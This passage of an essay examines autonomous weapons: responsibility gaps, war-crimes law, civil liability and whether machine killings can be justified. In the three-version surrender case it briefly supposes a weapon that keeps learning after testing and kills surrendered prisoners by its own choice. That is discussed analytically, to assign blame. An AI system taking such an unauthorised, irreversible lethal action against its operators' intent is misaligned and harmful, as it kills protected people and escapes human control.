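Most critics attack premise 3. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, use the comparison with child soldiers against it. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in Uganda, abducted children and made them fight. Its leader, Joseph Kony, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out, as are the adults who helped him arm them. Simpson and Müller accept that a child's crime can leave a responsibility gap. When two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger in England in 1993, nobody was fully responsible, assuming that the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it. But Kony gave children weapons. It is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone who is not yet competent to use it, or to let a learner drive alone, and whoever does so is responsible for the result. Simpson and Müller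 say the same of officers and politicians who send a nearly autonomous machine to war.

A defender of Sparrow can reply that this works only if handing over the weapon was negligent. When a learner passes her driving test, she becomes responsible for her own driving, and her instructor no longer is. A machine might pass an equally demanding test, making it reasonable to send out. Its testers would then no longer be responsible, but the machine could not become responsible in their place. This is a good reply if such a test is possible, but it is hard to see what the test would be for a machine that chooses its own ends.

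Without relying on negligence, Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, asks what exactly a commander controls. He grants that responsibility requires control. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order for which two things are true:

- if she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

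An officer who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound controls whether it bombs the compound. If she orders it to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, she does not control whether it bombs one particular column of soldiers, because in a similar situation it might have attacked another target or none. But she does control whether anyone in the region risks being bombed. Himmelreich calls this risk a probabilistic outcome and argues that she can be responsible for it.

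He supports this with two examples. In one, a killer starts a machine that will kill one of his two captives at random. He doesn't control which of them dies, but he is obviously responsible. In the other, the head of a mountain rescue team orders a risky attempt to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. She must answer for taking the risk, even if the decision was right and she deserves no blame. Himmelreich mostly discusses a weapon that mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets, but he thinks the argument also covers one that intends to kill them, because in both cases the officer took a chance that something would go wrong.

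Sparrow could accept nearly all of this. The killer in the example has arranged a murder no matter which captive dies, while the officer expected her order to lead to lawful attacks. Himmelreich also concedes that she may not be responsible for the bombing itself. Relatives who asked why the men died would learn why the officer had thought the risk worth taking, which is worth knowing, but they would not learn why the weapon killed those men.

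Other philosophers would hold the officer responsible for the deaths themselves. Himmelreich notes that three claims cannot all be true: the commander does not control the particular bombing, responsibility requires control, and the commander is responsible for the particular bombing. He rejects the third. Those who believe in moral luck deny that responsibility always requires control, because they think people can be responsible for how things happen to turn out. Others think it is enough that the deaths trace back to something the officer did control, such as the launch. Anyone who holds either view must abandon or loosen the principle that led Matthias to the gap.

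Champagne and Tonkens also give up the principle, arguing that consent can make a person responsible for killings that she neither caused nor controlled. They propose that someone senior, such as a president or a general, sign a "blank check" beforehand, accepting the blame and the praise for whatever the weapons do. A ship's captain already accepts responsibility for her officers' conduct as part of her job, even if nobody can trace it to anything she did. A leader who doubted the weapons would refuse to sign, and nobody should use them unless someone is willing to sign.

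Consent makes this fairer than picking a scapegoat afterwards, but it does not obviously make the punishment deserved. A mother who freely offers to serve her son's prison sentence does not become guilty of his crime. Champagne and Tonkens themselves want punishment to go only to those who deserve it. Someone who signs can take on a duty to explain, apologise and pay, and she does wrong if she signs recklessly, but signing does not make her the person who decided to kill the prisoners.

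### Sharing the responsibility

Sparrow considers each candidate separately, looking for one who can bear the responsibility alone. In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), Marcus Schulzke objected that a military hierarchy divides responsibility among people at different levels and limits the autonomy of everyone below the top. Soldiers choose whom to shoot, but within orders and rules that others have written. If an autonomous weapon had a place in the same hierarchy, its makers and its military and civilian superiors could each be responsible for their part in what it did. The American military divided responsibility in roughly this way when it penalised sixteen people for the Kunduz hospital attack.

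But if the designers, testers and officers all did their jobs properly, there is no fault for them to share. The philosopher John Danaher adds another difficulty in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*. Large teams build sophisticated robots, and no member controls the finished machine. Each member may deserve a little blame, but their combined blame may not match the gravity of the harm.

Replacing soldiers also removes the people who bear the most responsibility when a killing is deliberate. Many officers were partly responsible for My Lai, but Calley and the men who obeyed him did the shooting. In the surrender case, a machine takes their place, and Schulzke's approach has to assign their share of responsibility to people who did not want such a killing.

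### Punishing the machine

Premise 4 has fewer opponents. Champagne and Tonkens report one challenge from Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Jeroen van den Hoven, who suggest altering a violent robot's program so that it does not repeat the offence. This would serve one purpose of punishment, since courts imprison people partly to stop them offending again. Destroying the aircraft would serve the same purpose more thoroughly. It might also make the state that paid for it more careful, and might comfort some of the victims' relatives.

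People seem willing to blame machines. Danaher cites a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds in which participants held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy. However, they blamed it less when it explained what it was doing, even though an explanation should not affect whether a robot is capable of responsibility. Danaher warns that companies might exploit this willingness to blame machines by designing robots that attract the blame their makers deserve.

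None of this makes the machine responsible. When an airline grounds a faulty aircraft for repairs, nobody thinks it is punishing the aircraft. Champagne and Tonkens object that reprogramming a robot may prevent another atrocity but doesn't punish the one already committed. Someone who thinks punishment is only for prevention could answer that reprogramming does everything punishment is meant to do, and could reject Sparrow's assumption that punishment must involve suffering. But that person would also have less reason to insist on finding a culprit for every wrongful death, so premise 1 would lose some support too.

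### Does every wrongful death need a culprit?

Simpson and Müller attack premise 1 with the example of a bridge that collapses and kills people. If a lorry that was too heavy for the bridge brought it down, the driver is to blame. If the concrete contained too much sand, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge fell after rain expected only once in 300 years, and making it strong enough to survive would have taken money from better uses, nobody is to blame. They call the degree of reliability that a system morally ought to have its tolerance level. People who let a system fall short of that level are to blame for the harm that follows. If the system meets it and harm still occurs, nobody is to blame, though someone may owe compensation, as a drug company may when a worthwhile medicine has a rare side effect.

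Public authorities would have to set a tolerable error rate for an autonomous weapon, engineers would have to build the weapon to meet it, and commanders would have to stay within the stated conditions of use. Suppose the rate allowed the weapon to attack one civilian for every hundred combatants. Some civilians would die, and if everyone had done their duty, nobody would be to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this "blameworthiness gap" as long as the weapon distributes risk fairly.

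They explain fairness with an example from the philosopher James Lenman, adding a policy of their own. In the example, each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, and a government can choose how to reduce the risk.

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
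| Raise the risk for a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Help everyone, but unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Raising the risk for a minority saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it sacrifices a million people's safety for the benefit of others. The unequal policy in the last row leaves nobody worse off than before. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons could have the same effect. The soldiers they replace would face no risk, and enemy civilians would face less than they do now. Simpson and Müller set two conditions. The weapons must endanger those civilians less than an all-human army would, and the danger must be as low as the technology allows. Experts disagree on the empirical question of whether any weapon will meet the first condition in places full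 of civilians. That condition is easier to meet underwater, in space or in air-to-air combat.

Sparrow could make two good replies. First, Simpson and Müller apply this reasoning only to machines whose ends the programmers have fixed. An aircraft that kills prisoners out of revenge has not failed in the way a bridge fails, so for that case they have to rely on their argument about negligence. Second, their comparison assumes that the same war would happen without the machines. If a government would not have fought without them, enemy civilians should compare their risk with the risk they would have faced in peace. Simpson and Müller treat the worry that such weapons make war too likely as a serious objection they have not answered.

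Even so, they show that premise 1 is too strong if it requires a culprit for every wrongful death. Sparrow concedes this by making an exception for accidents. A more defensible version would require that someone can answer for the decision to impose the risk, and several people can answer for the choice of tolerance level.

People may still want a culprit when nobody deserves blame. Danaher calls this mismatch the retribution gap. People who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer to punish, and experiments suggest that they base the punishment on what the offender deserves rather than on deterrence. Robots will cause more harm as they do more work. Robots cannot deserve punishment, and their makers often won't either, because they neither intended the harm nor acted recklessly. Victims could still receive compensation, because the law can make someone pay without proof of fault. But retribution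 is harder to arrange, and Danaher fears that people will blame scapegoats.

He says he is concerned with everyday robots, not military ones, and the desire to punish is more uneven in war. Most Americans disapproved of Calley's conviction, and his victims were foreigners. The families of the dead would probably feel a retribution gap most strongly. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) responds differently, arguing that the intuitions behind the gap are unreliable because of where they come from. If the argument succeeds, an unsatisfied wish for retribution may be a social problem but not an injustice. Premise 1 would mostly survive, since Sparrow bases it on respect and on keeping the rules of war enforceable.

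### Three versions of the surrender case

The original story does not explain why the aircraft bombed men who had surrendered. Who is responsible depends on the reason.

- **A foreseeable fault.** Tests showed that the aircraft often misses signs of surrender at dusk. The makers disclosed this, and the officer sent it out at dusk anyway.
- **A known but small risk.** Tests showed that the aircraft very occasionally attacks surrendering soldiers, though less often than human crews do. Nobody knew how to make it safer, and the officer used it as instructed.
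- **Behaviour that no test could have shown.** The aircraft passed every test but went on learning in the field, and one day it decided to kill prisoners for reasons of its own.

These writers did not discuss exactly these versions, so the table applies their arguments to them.

| | Foreseeable fault | Known but small risk | Behaviour no test could have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | The officer | The officer, as with artillery | Nobody |
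| Simpson and Müller | The officer | Nobody is to blame, but someone may owe compensation | Those who entrusted weapons to such a machine |
| Schulzke | The officer and any superiors who approved | Everyone who set or accepted the risk, in shares | The makers and superiors, in shares |
| Himmelreich | The officer, who is also to blame | The officer must answer for the risk but may not be to blame | The officer must answer for the risk, if some such failure was foreseeable |
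| Champagne and Tonkens | Whoever signed beforehand, as well as the officer | Whoever signed beforehand | Whoever signed beforehand |
| Danaher (who deserves punishment) | The officer, if reckless | Probably nobody | Nobody |

Everyone can blame the officer who ignored the warning about dusk, whether or not the weapon was autonomous. In the case of the small risk, Sparrow would hold the officer responsible for deciding to use the weapon, while Simpson and Müller would say that nobody is to blame for the deaths. These views are compatible, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. The officer can explain that he knew the risk and that human crews would have been more dangerous. If there is still a gap in responsibility, the same gap exists when artillery or medicines cause deaths.

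There is real disagreement when no test could have shown the behaviour, and here the critics have a strong argument. An officer who knows that a machine keeps changing after its tests also knows that the tests do not limit what it might do. He is therefore reckless to arm it and send it out, whatever it then does, and the case becomes much like the foreseeable fault. He escapes blame only if he had good reason to think the tests were enough. But even a reckless officer is guilty of less than the bombing seems to call for, because he gambled with the prisoners' lives and only the machine decided to kill them.

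A small responsibility gap therefore remains. It arises only when a weapon sets its own goals, and it is widest when everyone had good reason to trust the weapon. Premise 1 rules out only weapons that typically leave such gaps, so the argument gives no reason to ban those now in service. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further, arguing that autonomous systems need not create a gap at all and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

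Responsibility gaps also arise outside weapons. Matthias found them in lifts, and the Bulger case left one with no machine involved. But an autonomous weapon would often replace a person who could have been guilty of the deaths, unlike a bridge that collapses in a flood. A pilot who knowingly bombed surrendering soldiers would be a war criminal, but if a machine does it, the worst charge against anyone may be that he took a bad risk.

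## Can the law hold anyone liable for such a killing?

Taking a bad risk in war is a crime under some bodies of law but not others. The officer whose aircraft bombed the surrendering soldiers could face an international court or a court-martial. The families of the dead might sue his government or the manufacturer, and their state might bring a claim against his state. Each kind of case requires different proof, and several can end without anyone finding out why the aircraft dropped the bomb.

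### The state of mind for a war crime

Killing a soldier who has surrendered is a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). A prosecutor must prove both the act and a guilty state of mind. The act is clear in the surrender case, but the ICC can try only human beings, so the prosecutor must find a person who had that state of mind.

Article 30 of the Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the 2014 appeal of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the court's judges took those words to mean virtual certainty. An officer who set the aircraft to bomb everyone in the column, surrendering or not, would meet this test. The officer in Sparrow's story would not, because he expected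 lawful attacks. He helped cause the deaths, but as Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains, causing an attack does not make someone criminally responsible without intent, knowledge or recklessness.

Unintended machine errors therefore usually fall outside Article 30. The officer who ignored the warning that his aircraft often missed signs of surrender at dusk may fall outside it too, because he could not have been virtually certain that any soldiers would surrender that evening. The ICC might have to acquit him even though he is plainly to blame.

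The officer acted recklessly. The Red Cross commentary on the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions describes recklessness as accepting the possibility of a result without being certain of it, and counts it as acting wilfully. In 2000, a trial chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness as sufficient. Kevin Jon Heller notes in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that recklessness sometimes suffices under customary international law, the unwritten law that arises from what states do and accept as binding. Another court might therefore convict an officer whom the ICC would acquit. Even there, the prosecutor might have to show that the officer knew the soldiers had surrendered.

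Recklessness also needs a limit. Heller describes it as activating a weapon while knowing that a war crime could result. Taken literally, that description would cover an officer who activated a well-tested aircraft with a tiny known error rate, and every gunner who knows that shells go astray. To avoid convicting them all, a court would have to ask whether taking the risk was unreasonable.

Some lawyers would go further and punish negligence when the weapon is autonomous. Negligence is the failure to guard against a risk that a careful person would have foreseen. In *War Torts*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) warned that the legal fixes proposed by then could undermine the law they were meant to support. Accidents are common in war, so if every careless death were a war crime, nearly every commander would be a war criminal and the label would soon mean little.

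### Do human soldiers leave the same gap?

*Mind the Gap* (2015), written by Human Rights Watch with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, makes the best-known case that there is a legal gap. It concerns weapons that no person effectively supervises, which Human Rights Watch thought did not yet exist. It argues that until now a human being has always chosen the target, and a court could try that person. A machine could carry out a criminal act but could not have criminal intent, and the people around it would usually lack intent too, because they would not have foreseen the attack. Even if one of them did intend it, the operator and the programmers could blame each other. Human Rights Watch concludes that such weapons would weaken deterrence and deny victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty person condemned, and that states should ban them.

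Heller, who also advises the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, accepts that some errors will leave nobody guilty, but he denies that this is peculiar to machines. A bombardier commits no crime if wind carries a bomb aimed at a military base into a nearby neighbourhood, and neither does a soldier who shoots a small child because he honestly mistakes a stuffed animal for a grenade. An honest mistake, even a grossly negligent one, rules out the guilty state of mind. The attack on the hospital in Kunduz also ended without criminal charges, which suggests that this comparison is realistic.

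Heller thinks that having many people involved may even make a conviction easier. He imagines a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know about this fault, but the programmer who had tested it did. Heller would convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime. That charge is awkward because it normally requires someone else to have committed a crime, and the officer did not. But the example shows that a court should look beyond the person who launched the weapon. Digital records of orders and programming could help it do so.

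Human Rights Watch compares the machine with a soldier who commits a crime, while Heller compares it with one who makes a mistake. Heller denies that autonomous weapons decide anything, because they only apply targeting rules people gave them. He seems to be right about the weapons now in service, and for them an honest mistake is the fairer comparison. But the aircraft in Sparrow's example knew that the soldiers had surrendered, so using it instead of a pilot would remove someone who could be prosecuted.

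For more ordinary weapons, Heller thinks the important question is whether they will make blameless errors more often than soldiers do. He expects that they will eventually make fewer, because they do not get tired, frightened or angry, though he does not claim that today's weapons already make fewer errors. Even with a lower error rate, unpunished deaths might not fall if armies used the weapons for many more attacks.

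### Command responsibility

A commander can be guilty of a crime that he neither ordered nor wanted. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, he is liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is much easier to meet than Article 30's requirement of intent and knowledge. The standard is higher for civilian superiors, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

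Article 28 applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and the aircraft has not, because it has no guilty state of mind. Even if a court ignored this obstacle, Human Rights Watch finds that a commander cannot punish a machine and may be unable to stop an attack that happens faster than he can react. If one aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers, it is also unclear whether that should warn its commander about that aircraft alone, every aircraft of the same model, or everything that runs the same software. Human Rights Watch fears that a machine could kill unlawfully several times before anyone had a duty to stop it.

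Heller agrees with nearly all scholars that a machine cannot be the subordinate, but the people who operate it can be. Suppose a technician secretly alters the aircraft so that it ignores white flags. The technician is a war criminal, and so is his commander if the commander should have known and did nothing. The prosecutor need not identify the technician. In the case of the Bosnian commander Naser Orić, the Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2006 that it was enough to show that the culprits belonged to a group under the commander's control. Heller applies the same reasoning to executives who supervise a defence contractor's programmers. He finds a gap unique to autonomous weapons only where nobody can identify the human culprit and the culprit's group is outside any military or civilian chain of command.

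A first failure also makes it harder to plead ignorance after a second. An officer who knows that his aircraft has already bombed surrendering soldiers is reckless if he launches it again without finding out why. He would then be directly responsible, at least in a court that accepts recklessness, and the court would not need Article 28.

The law still treats commanding soldiers differently from commanding machines. Under Article 28, a careless commander can go to prison for failing to supervise soldiers who murder prisoners, but the article does not apply if the same carelessness leads his autonomous aircraft to kill them. Heller can reply that Article 28 would not apply to soldiers who killed the prisoners by mistake either. The difference is therefore greatest where machines replace soldiers who might have murdered someone, and the machines might prevent some of those murders.

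### Courts-martial

A country's own military law can punish carelessness. In the American armed forces, dereliction of duty includes neglecting a duty that one knew or should have known about. Negligent homicide is an unlawful killing caused by a lack of reasonable care, and carries up to three years in prison. If the aircraft's instructions warned against using it at dusk, a prosecutor could charge the officer with either offence. An officer who followed the instructions and accepted a small, reasonable risk would be guilty of neither.

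There is an old precedent for punishing negligence when the victims are enemy soldiers. In 1921 a German court in Leipzig convicted Captain Benno Crusius of causing death through culpable negligence and sentenced him to two years in prison. He had passed on what he wrongly believed was an order to kill wounded French soldiers. (A modern court would probably say that he acted intentionally, because obeying an order to kill the wounded is no defence.)

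Military law therefore fills much of the gap that international criminal law leaves, but it depends on an army's willingness to prosecute its own members. An army could respond to an autonomous weapon's failure with administrative penalties alone, as the American military did after Kunduz.

### Suing the government or the manufacturer

Civil courts can award damages for carelessness without deciding that anyone is a criminal. The difficulty is finding a defendant whom the families can sue. Human Rights Watch concentrated on American law because the United States is unusually friendly to people who bring lawsuits and is a leader in the technology. The American government is immune from suit unless it agrees otherwise. The Federal Tort Claims Act waives that immunity for many accidents, but it makes exceptions for:

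- policy choices, which would probably include the choice of a weapon;
- combat activities in wartime;
- claims that arise in a foreign country.

Any one of these could defeat the families' claim. After the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board, the combat exception prevented relatives from suing the government. Suing in the victims' own country may also fail. In 2012 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, held that Germany was immune from civil suits in Italy even over serious violations of the laws of war.

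Human Rights Watch thought in 2015 that manufacturers were almost as safe from liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court shielded suppliers of military equipment from liability if the government had approved precise specifications, the equipment met them and the supplier had warned the government of known dangers. Human Rights Watch also believed that manufacturers were immune from claims over wartime acts in general.

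The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) makes that account too broad. The case concerned a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber worked on the base for the military contractor Fluor, and the Army found that Fluor's poor supervision was the main contributing factor. Winston Hencely, a soldier left permanently disabled by the bomb, sued Fluor for negligence. The Court revived his claim by six votes to three, holding that a contractor has no blanket protection merely because the harm occurred in a war zone, if the military neither ordered nor authorised what the contractor did.

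Fluor was providing services, not selling weapons, so *Boyle* still matters to the maker of a faulty aircraft. But the Court emphasised that the *Boyle* defence would not normally cover a stock model or a fault that the government's specifications did not address. If the military had specified how the aircraft should recognise surrender, its maker would probably be protected from liability. The families would have a better claim if the military had left that to the maker, or if the maker had hidden tests that showed the problem at dusk.

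They would still have to prove their case. As Human Rights Watch points out, killing the wrong people does not prove that a weapon was defective, and there may be no similar weapon to compare it with. Families abroad would need money, lawyers and technical experts, and the government could claim that the technology was secret. In *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* (Davey 2016), the philosopher Peter Asaro says that the military could sue a supplier over a bad product but that a wrongly targeted victim has "no real legal recourse". After *Hencely*, this is slightly too pessimistic about manufacturers but still broadly true of governments.

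A lawsuit can also uncover information. In his dissent in *Hencely*, Justice Samuel Alito objected that the company might demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders about their decisions. This could give families a reason to sue if they want to know why the aircraft bombed their relatives. They may still learn little if the company settles with them before trial.

### State responsibility and war torts

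International law treats an army's conduct as the conduct of its state. A state that breaks the laws of war owes reparation, which can include compensation, an admission of the breach or an apology. The claimant does not need to show which official was at fault, so the finding names no individual.

Usually only another state can bring such a claim, and the International Court of Justice can hear it only if both states have accepted its authority. In 2005 the court found Uganda responsible for killings and other abuses by its troops in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It did not set compensation until 2022, when it awarded $325 million to the Congolese state, not to the victims.

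There must also have been a breach. The 1977 protocol protects people whom an attacker recognises, or should recognise, as having surrendered, but it is unclear how this applies when no person is watching. A state could argue that it had tested the aircraft properly and taken every feasible precaution, and that the deaths were therefore a lawful accident. Crootof (2022), in a later article also called *War Torts*, points out that international law gives individual civilians no remedy for harm they suffer in war, and that nobody is liable for unintended, lawful harm.

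Crootof's solution is an international law of torts. A tort is a wrong for which someone must compensate the victim, whether or not it is also a crime. Her earlier article argued that criminal law deals with wilful and blameworthy acts, while tort law is meant for unintended injuries. The accidents of the Industrial Revolution helped create modern tort law, and she thought autonomous weapons might similarly help create a law of "war torts". A state would have to pay when its weapon committed a serious violation of the laws of war, even if nobody was guilty of a crime. Her later proposal would also make states pay for lawful acts that harm civilians, with any kind of weapon. The surrendering soldiers were not civilians, so their families would have to rely on the earlier proposal.

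Making the state that chose to use the weapon pay for the killing would avoid the problem of intent. It would also give the state a financial reason to test its weapons more carefully, although a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of war. The greatest obstacle is that states would have to agree to pay.

Human Rights Watch objects to a similar idea, a compensation scheme in which victims would need to prove only that they had been harmed. It says this would not be accountability, because victims are also entitled to see those responsible punished. The objection applies less to Crootof's proposal, because she wants war torts to exist alongside criminal law. The United States, for example, made payments after Staff Sergeant Bales's murders and also prosecuted him.

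War torts do less to ensure that anyone gives reasons. If the families had to prove only that the aircraft killed surrendering soldiers, they could receive money fairly quickly, but nobody would have to explain why it happened. If they also had to prove that someone had been careless, a court would have to examine the tests and the decision to launch, but the families would often lose for lack of evidence. A state could publish its own investigation when it paid, but the duty to pay would not by itself require it to.

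The table shows what each route could offer after the bombing in the surrender case.

| Legal route | Who is named | What must be proved | What the victims' side receives | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War crime (direct responsibility) | A person who used or programmed the aircraft | Intent and knowledge at the ICC; recklessness may be enough elsewhere | A conviction and possibly reparations | The evidence and reasons in a judgment, except for secret material |
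| Command responsibility | A commander or civilian superior | A subordinate's crime, effective control, the required knowledge, and failure to prevent or punish the crime | A conviction and possibly reparations | How supervision failed |
| Military law | An officer or operator, if there is a trial | Neglect of a duty, or carelessness that caused the deaths | A conviction, but usually no damages | The evidence at an open trial, but often little after a reprimand |
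| Suit against the US government | The state | Negligence, in a case that avoids every exception | Usually nothing | Usually little, because the case ends before the evidence comes out |
| Suit against the manufacturer | The company | A defect or negligence that the *Boyle* defence does not cover | Damages or a settlement | Possibly documents and testimony, but little after an early settlement |
| State responsibility | The state | A breach of international law | Compensation, an admission or an apology, usually through their own state | Whether the state broke the law, and perhaps why |
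| War torts (proposed) | The state | A serious violation by its weapon, or harm to civilians under the later proposal | Compensation | Possibly only that the state paid |

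## Can a machine's decision to kill be justified to anyone?

The families of the surrendered soldiers could be compensated and still not know why the aircraft bombed them. In asking why, they could be seeking an explanation, which gives the causes of the killing, or a justification, which gives the reasons that counted in favour of it. When an avalanche kills a climber, for example, the death has an explanation but no justification.

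### What a technical record can show

Heller quotes a simplified targeting rule under which a weapon aims and fires if the camera image matches an image in its database with a probability of more than 95%, and otherwise keeps searching. Suppose a weapon following this rule kills a man in a village, and the army gives his family a perfect technical record, with the time, the place, the camera image and a 97% match with an armed fighter. Engineers can trace every step from the camera to the missile. The family would know what caused the death, but not whether there was any good reason for it.

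The man may have been a fighter on his way to attack a patrol. He may have been a farmer carrying a metal tube, one of the objects that a weapon would have to distinguish from a rifle, as Sparrow points out in *Robots and Respect* (2016). Or he may have been a farmer with a real rifle, since men in many parts of the world carry weapons without taking part in any war. The record could be identical in all three cases, but only the first killing would be justified. A 97% match is evidence that there is a reason to kill the man, but it is not itself a reason.

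A soldier who shot the farmer could say that he had mistaken the tube for a rifle. That belief was false, so it would not justify the killing, but it might excuse him, and an investigator could ask whether he had good grounds for it. With the machine, the investigator would have to question the people who chose the rule. They might reply that a 95% threshold leads to fewer mistakes than soldiers make, or that they had expected no civilians in the area. These are reasons for a policy of using the weapon, and the army could have given them before anyone died. The family is asking for a justification after the fact, with reasons for this particular killing.

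### Reasons that someone could give the victim

Thomas Nagel (1972), in *War and Massacre*, explains why reasons addressed to one person might matter. Writing during the Vietnam War, he rejected the idea that anything is permissible in war if enough good comes of it. He argues that an attacker must be able to justify hostile treatment of a person by something about that person. A soldier may fire a machine gun at a man who is throwing grenades at him, but may not shoot the man's wife and children to distract him, even if that would stop the grenades just as well.

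Nagel tentatively connects this principle with what an attacker could say to the victim. A soldier about to bayonet an enemy could say to him, "It's either you or me." But nobody could tell the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn to give their government an incentive to surrender. That justification is offered to the world at large, since nothing about those people made them the right ones to attack. An attack without a reason that concerns the victim becomes what Nagel calls a "purely bureaucratic operation".

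A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total benefit and harm, could object that a reasonable victim would accept the wider kind of reason too. Nagel replies that treating someone horribly puts the attacker in a special relation to the victim, and that the attacker may have to defend the act in terms of that relation. He admits this suggestion needs much more work. He also accepts that in an extreme case someone may have no choice but to do something terrible, but denies that this makes the act all right.

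Some attacks by autonomous weapons could pass Nagel's test, although he was not writing about such weapons. If a weapon destroys an advancing tank, the officer who launched it could justify the attack to the tank's crew by saying that the crew were attacking her side's positions. That reason concerns them, even though she did not know which tank the weapon would hit.

The test is harder to pass when a weapon selects people by less direct signs. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz warn that software may mark someone as a target because of statistical patterns that have little to do with who he is, how he behaves or what he intends. The fact that someone moved around like a fighter may be evidence that he is one, but it is not itself a reason to kill him. People make the same kind of inference, as the drone operators in Kabul did when they misread a driver's errands.

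### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow uses Nagel's principle to look for an objection that would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon. He thinks the case for autonomous weapons is stronger than most critics have admitted, because machines may be able to tell military from civilian targets very reliably in submarine or air-to-air combat. But in his view, the rule of distinction also requires attackers to acknowledge the humanity of the people they attack, by considering whether something about those people makes them legitimate targets. If a machine selects the target, nobody considers that question about the particular person who dies, and in some sense, he writes, "there is no one who decides" whether that person should live.

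Sparrow recognises that this objection treats the machine as the killer. If it is only a tool, the officer who launches it is the killer, and she can stand in the right relation to the people she intends to kill. She doesn't know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates.

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, apply this comparison more widely by asking whether each moral objection to autonomous weapons would also apply to long-range weapons that people guide. If it would, anyone who accepts the long-range weapons needs a reason beyond the officer's ignorance of her victims' identities to reject the autonomous ones. Heller adds examples of weapons and tactics without a specific target. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within its range,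 and soldiers who lay down barrage fire aim at an area. Sparrow notes that the comparison may also make people more uneasy about the weapons they already accept.

Sparrow's second argument is that, even if the relation exists, it is one of disrespect. What counts as respectful treatment depends partly on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots with a licence to kill, and he takes such revulsion to mean that sending a robot to kill someone also expresses contempt. This would justify a treaty banning the weapons, although he concedes that an argument from convention is weaker than many critics would like.

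The survey is not strong evidence for this. People might dislike killer robots because they expect them to kill more civilians, which would show nothing about respect. Skerker and colleagues also think survey data need critical assessment before they can settle the matter. They point out that poison gas and napalm cause gratuitous suffering, whereas autonomous weapons need not. Using a machine that was much better at avoiding civilians might even show them more respect than using soldiers.

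However, Skerker and colleagues are not defending the weapons, and they have an objection of their own:

1. Soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked by soldiers on the other.
2. They give it up only to agents who can reason about whether to kill and who understand the value of human life.
3. A machine cannot understand this, because it has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die.
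4. An officer cannot transfer her permission to kill to something that cannot understand what the permission involves.
5. Therefore an officer who sends a machine to select and kill enemy soldiers breaks the agreement and disrespects them.

This explains why a cruise missile might be acceptable when an autonomous weapon is not, since a person chooses the missile's target. But the homing torpedo is harder to explain, because it also finds its own target. Heller could argue that the officer transfers nothing to either weapon, since both carry out her intentions. The argument also assumes that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill. McMahan rejects this, and Skerker and colleagues do not expect to persuade such sceptics. The agreement also does not explain what is owed to the farmer, because civilians never gave up their right not to be attacked.

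### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) raise a different objection in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They argue that it matters why soldiers kill, as well as whom. In their view, acting for a reason requires something like beliefs and desires, which machines lack, so a machine cannot kill for the right reasons even if it kills only people a good soldier would have killed.

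Purves and colleagues compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier who follows orders but does not care about the moral reasons behind them. They also imagine a racist who joins a just war to kill people he hates, but attacks only legitimate targets. Many people would not want either man in their army, even though his victims are no worse off than if a better soldier had killed them. They do not treat this objection as decisive, because a large enough moral improvement over human soldiers could outweigh it. They also accept that the objection has an odd consequence for landmines. It would apply to a mine that could recognise and spare civilians but not to an ordinary mine, because only the first would choose its victims, though that mine might still be better overall.

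Susanne Burri (2018), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, examines four arguments against autonomous weapons and finds none convincing. As Ognjen Arandjelović reports in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, she complains that nobody has explained why it matters that a machine does not act for moral reasons if it always acts rightly. She thinks a sociopath is a poor comparison for the machine, because he behaves well only while a better person gives him orders. She accepts that it would be disrespectful for someone who can act for moral reasons to kill without them, but thinks this criticism does not apply to something that cannot act for such reasons.

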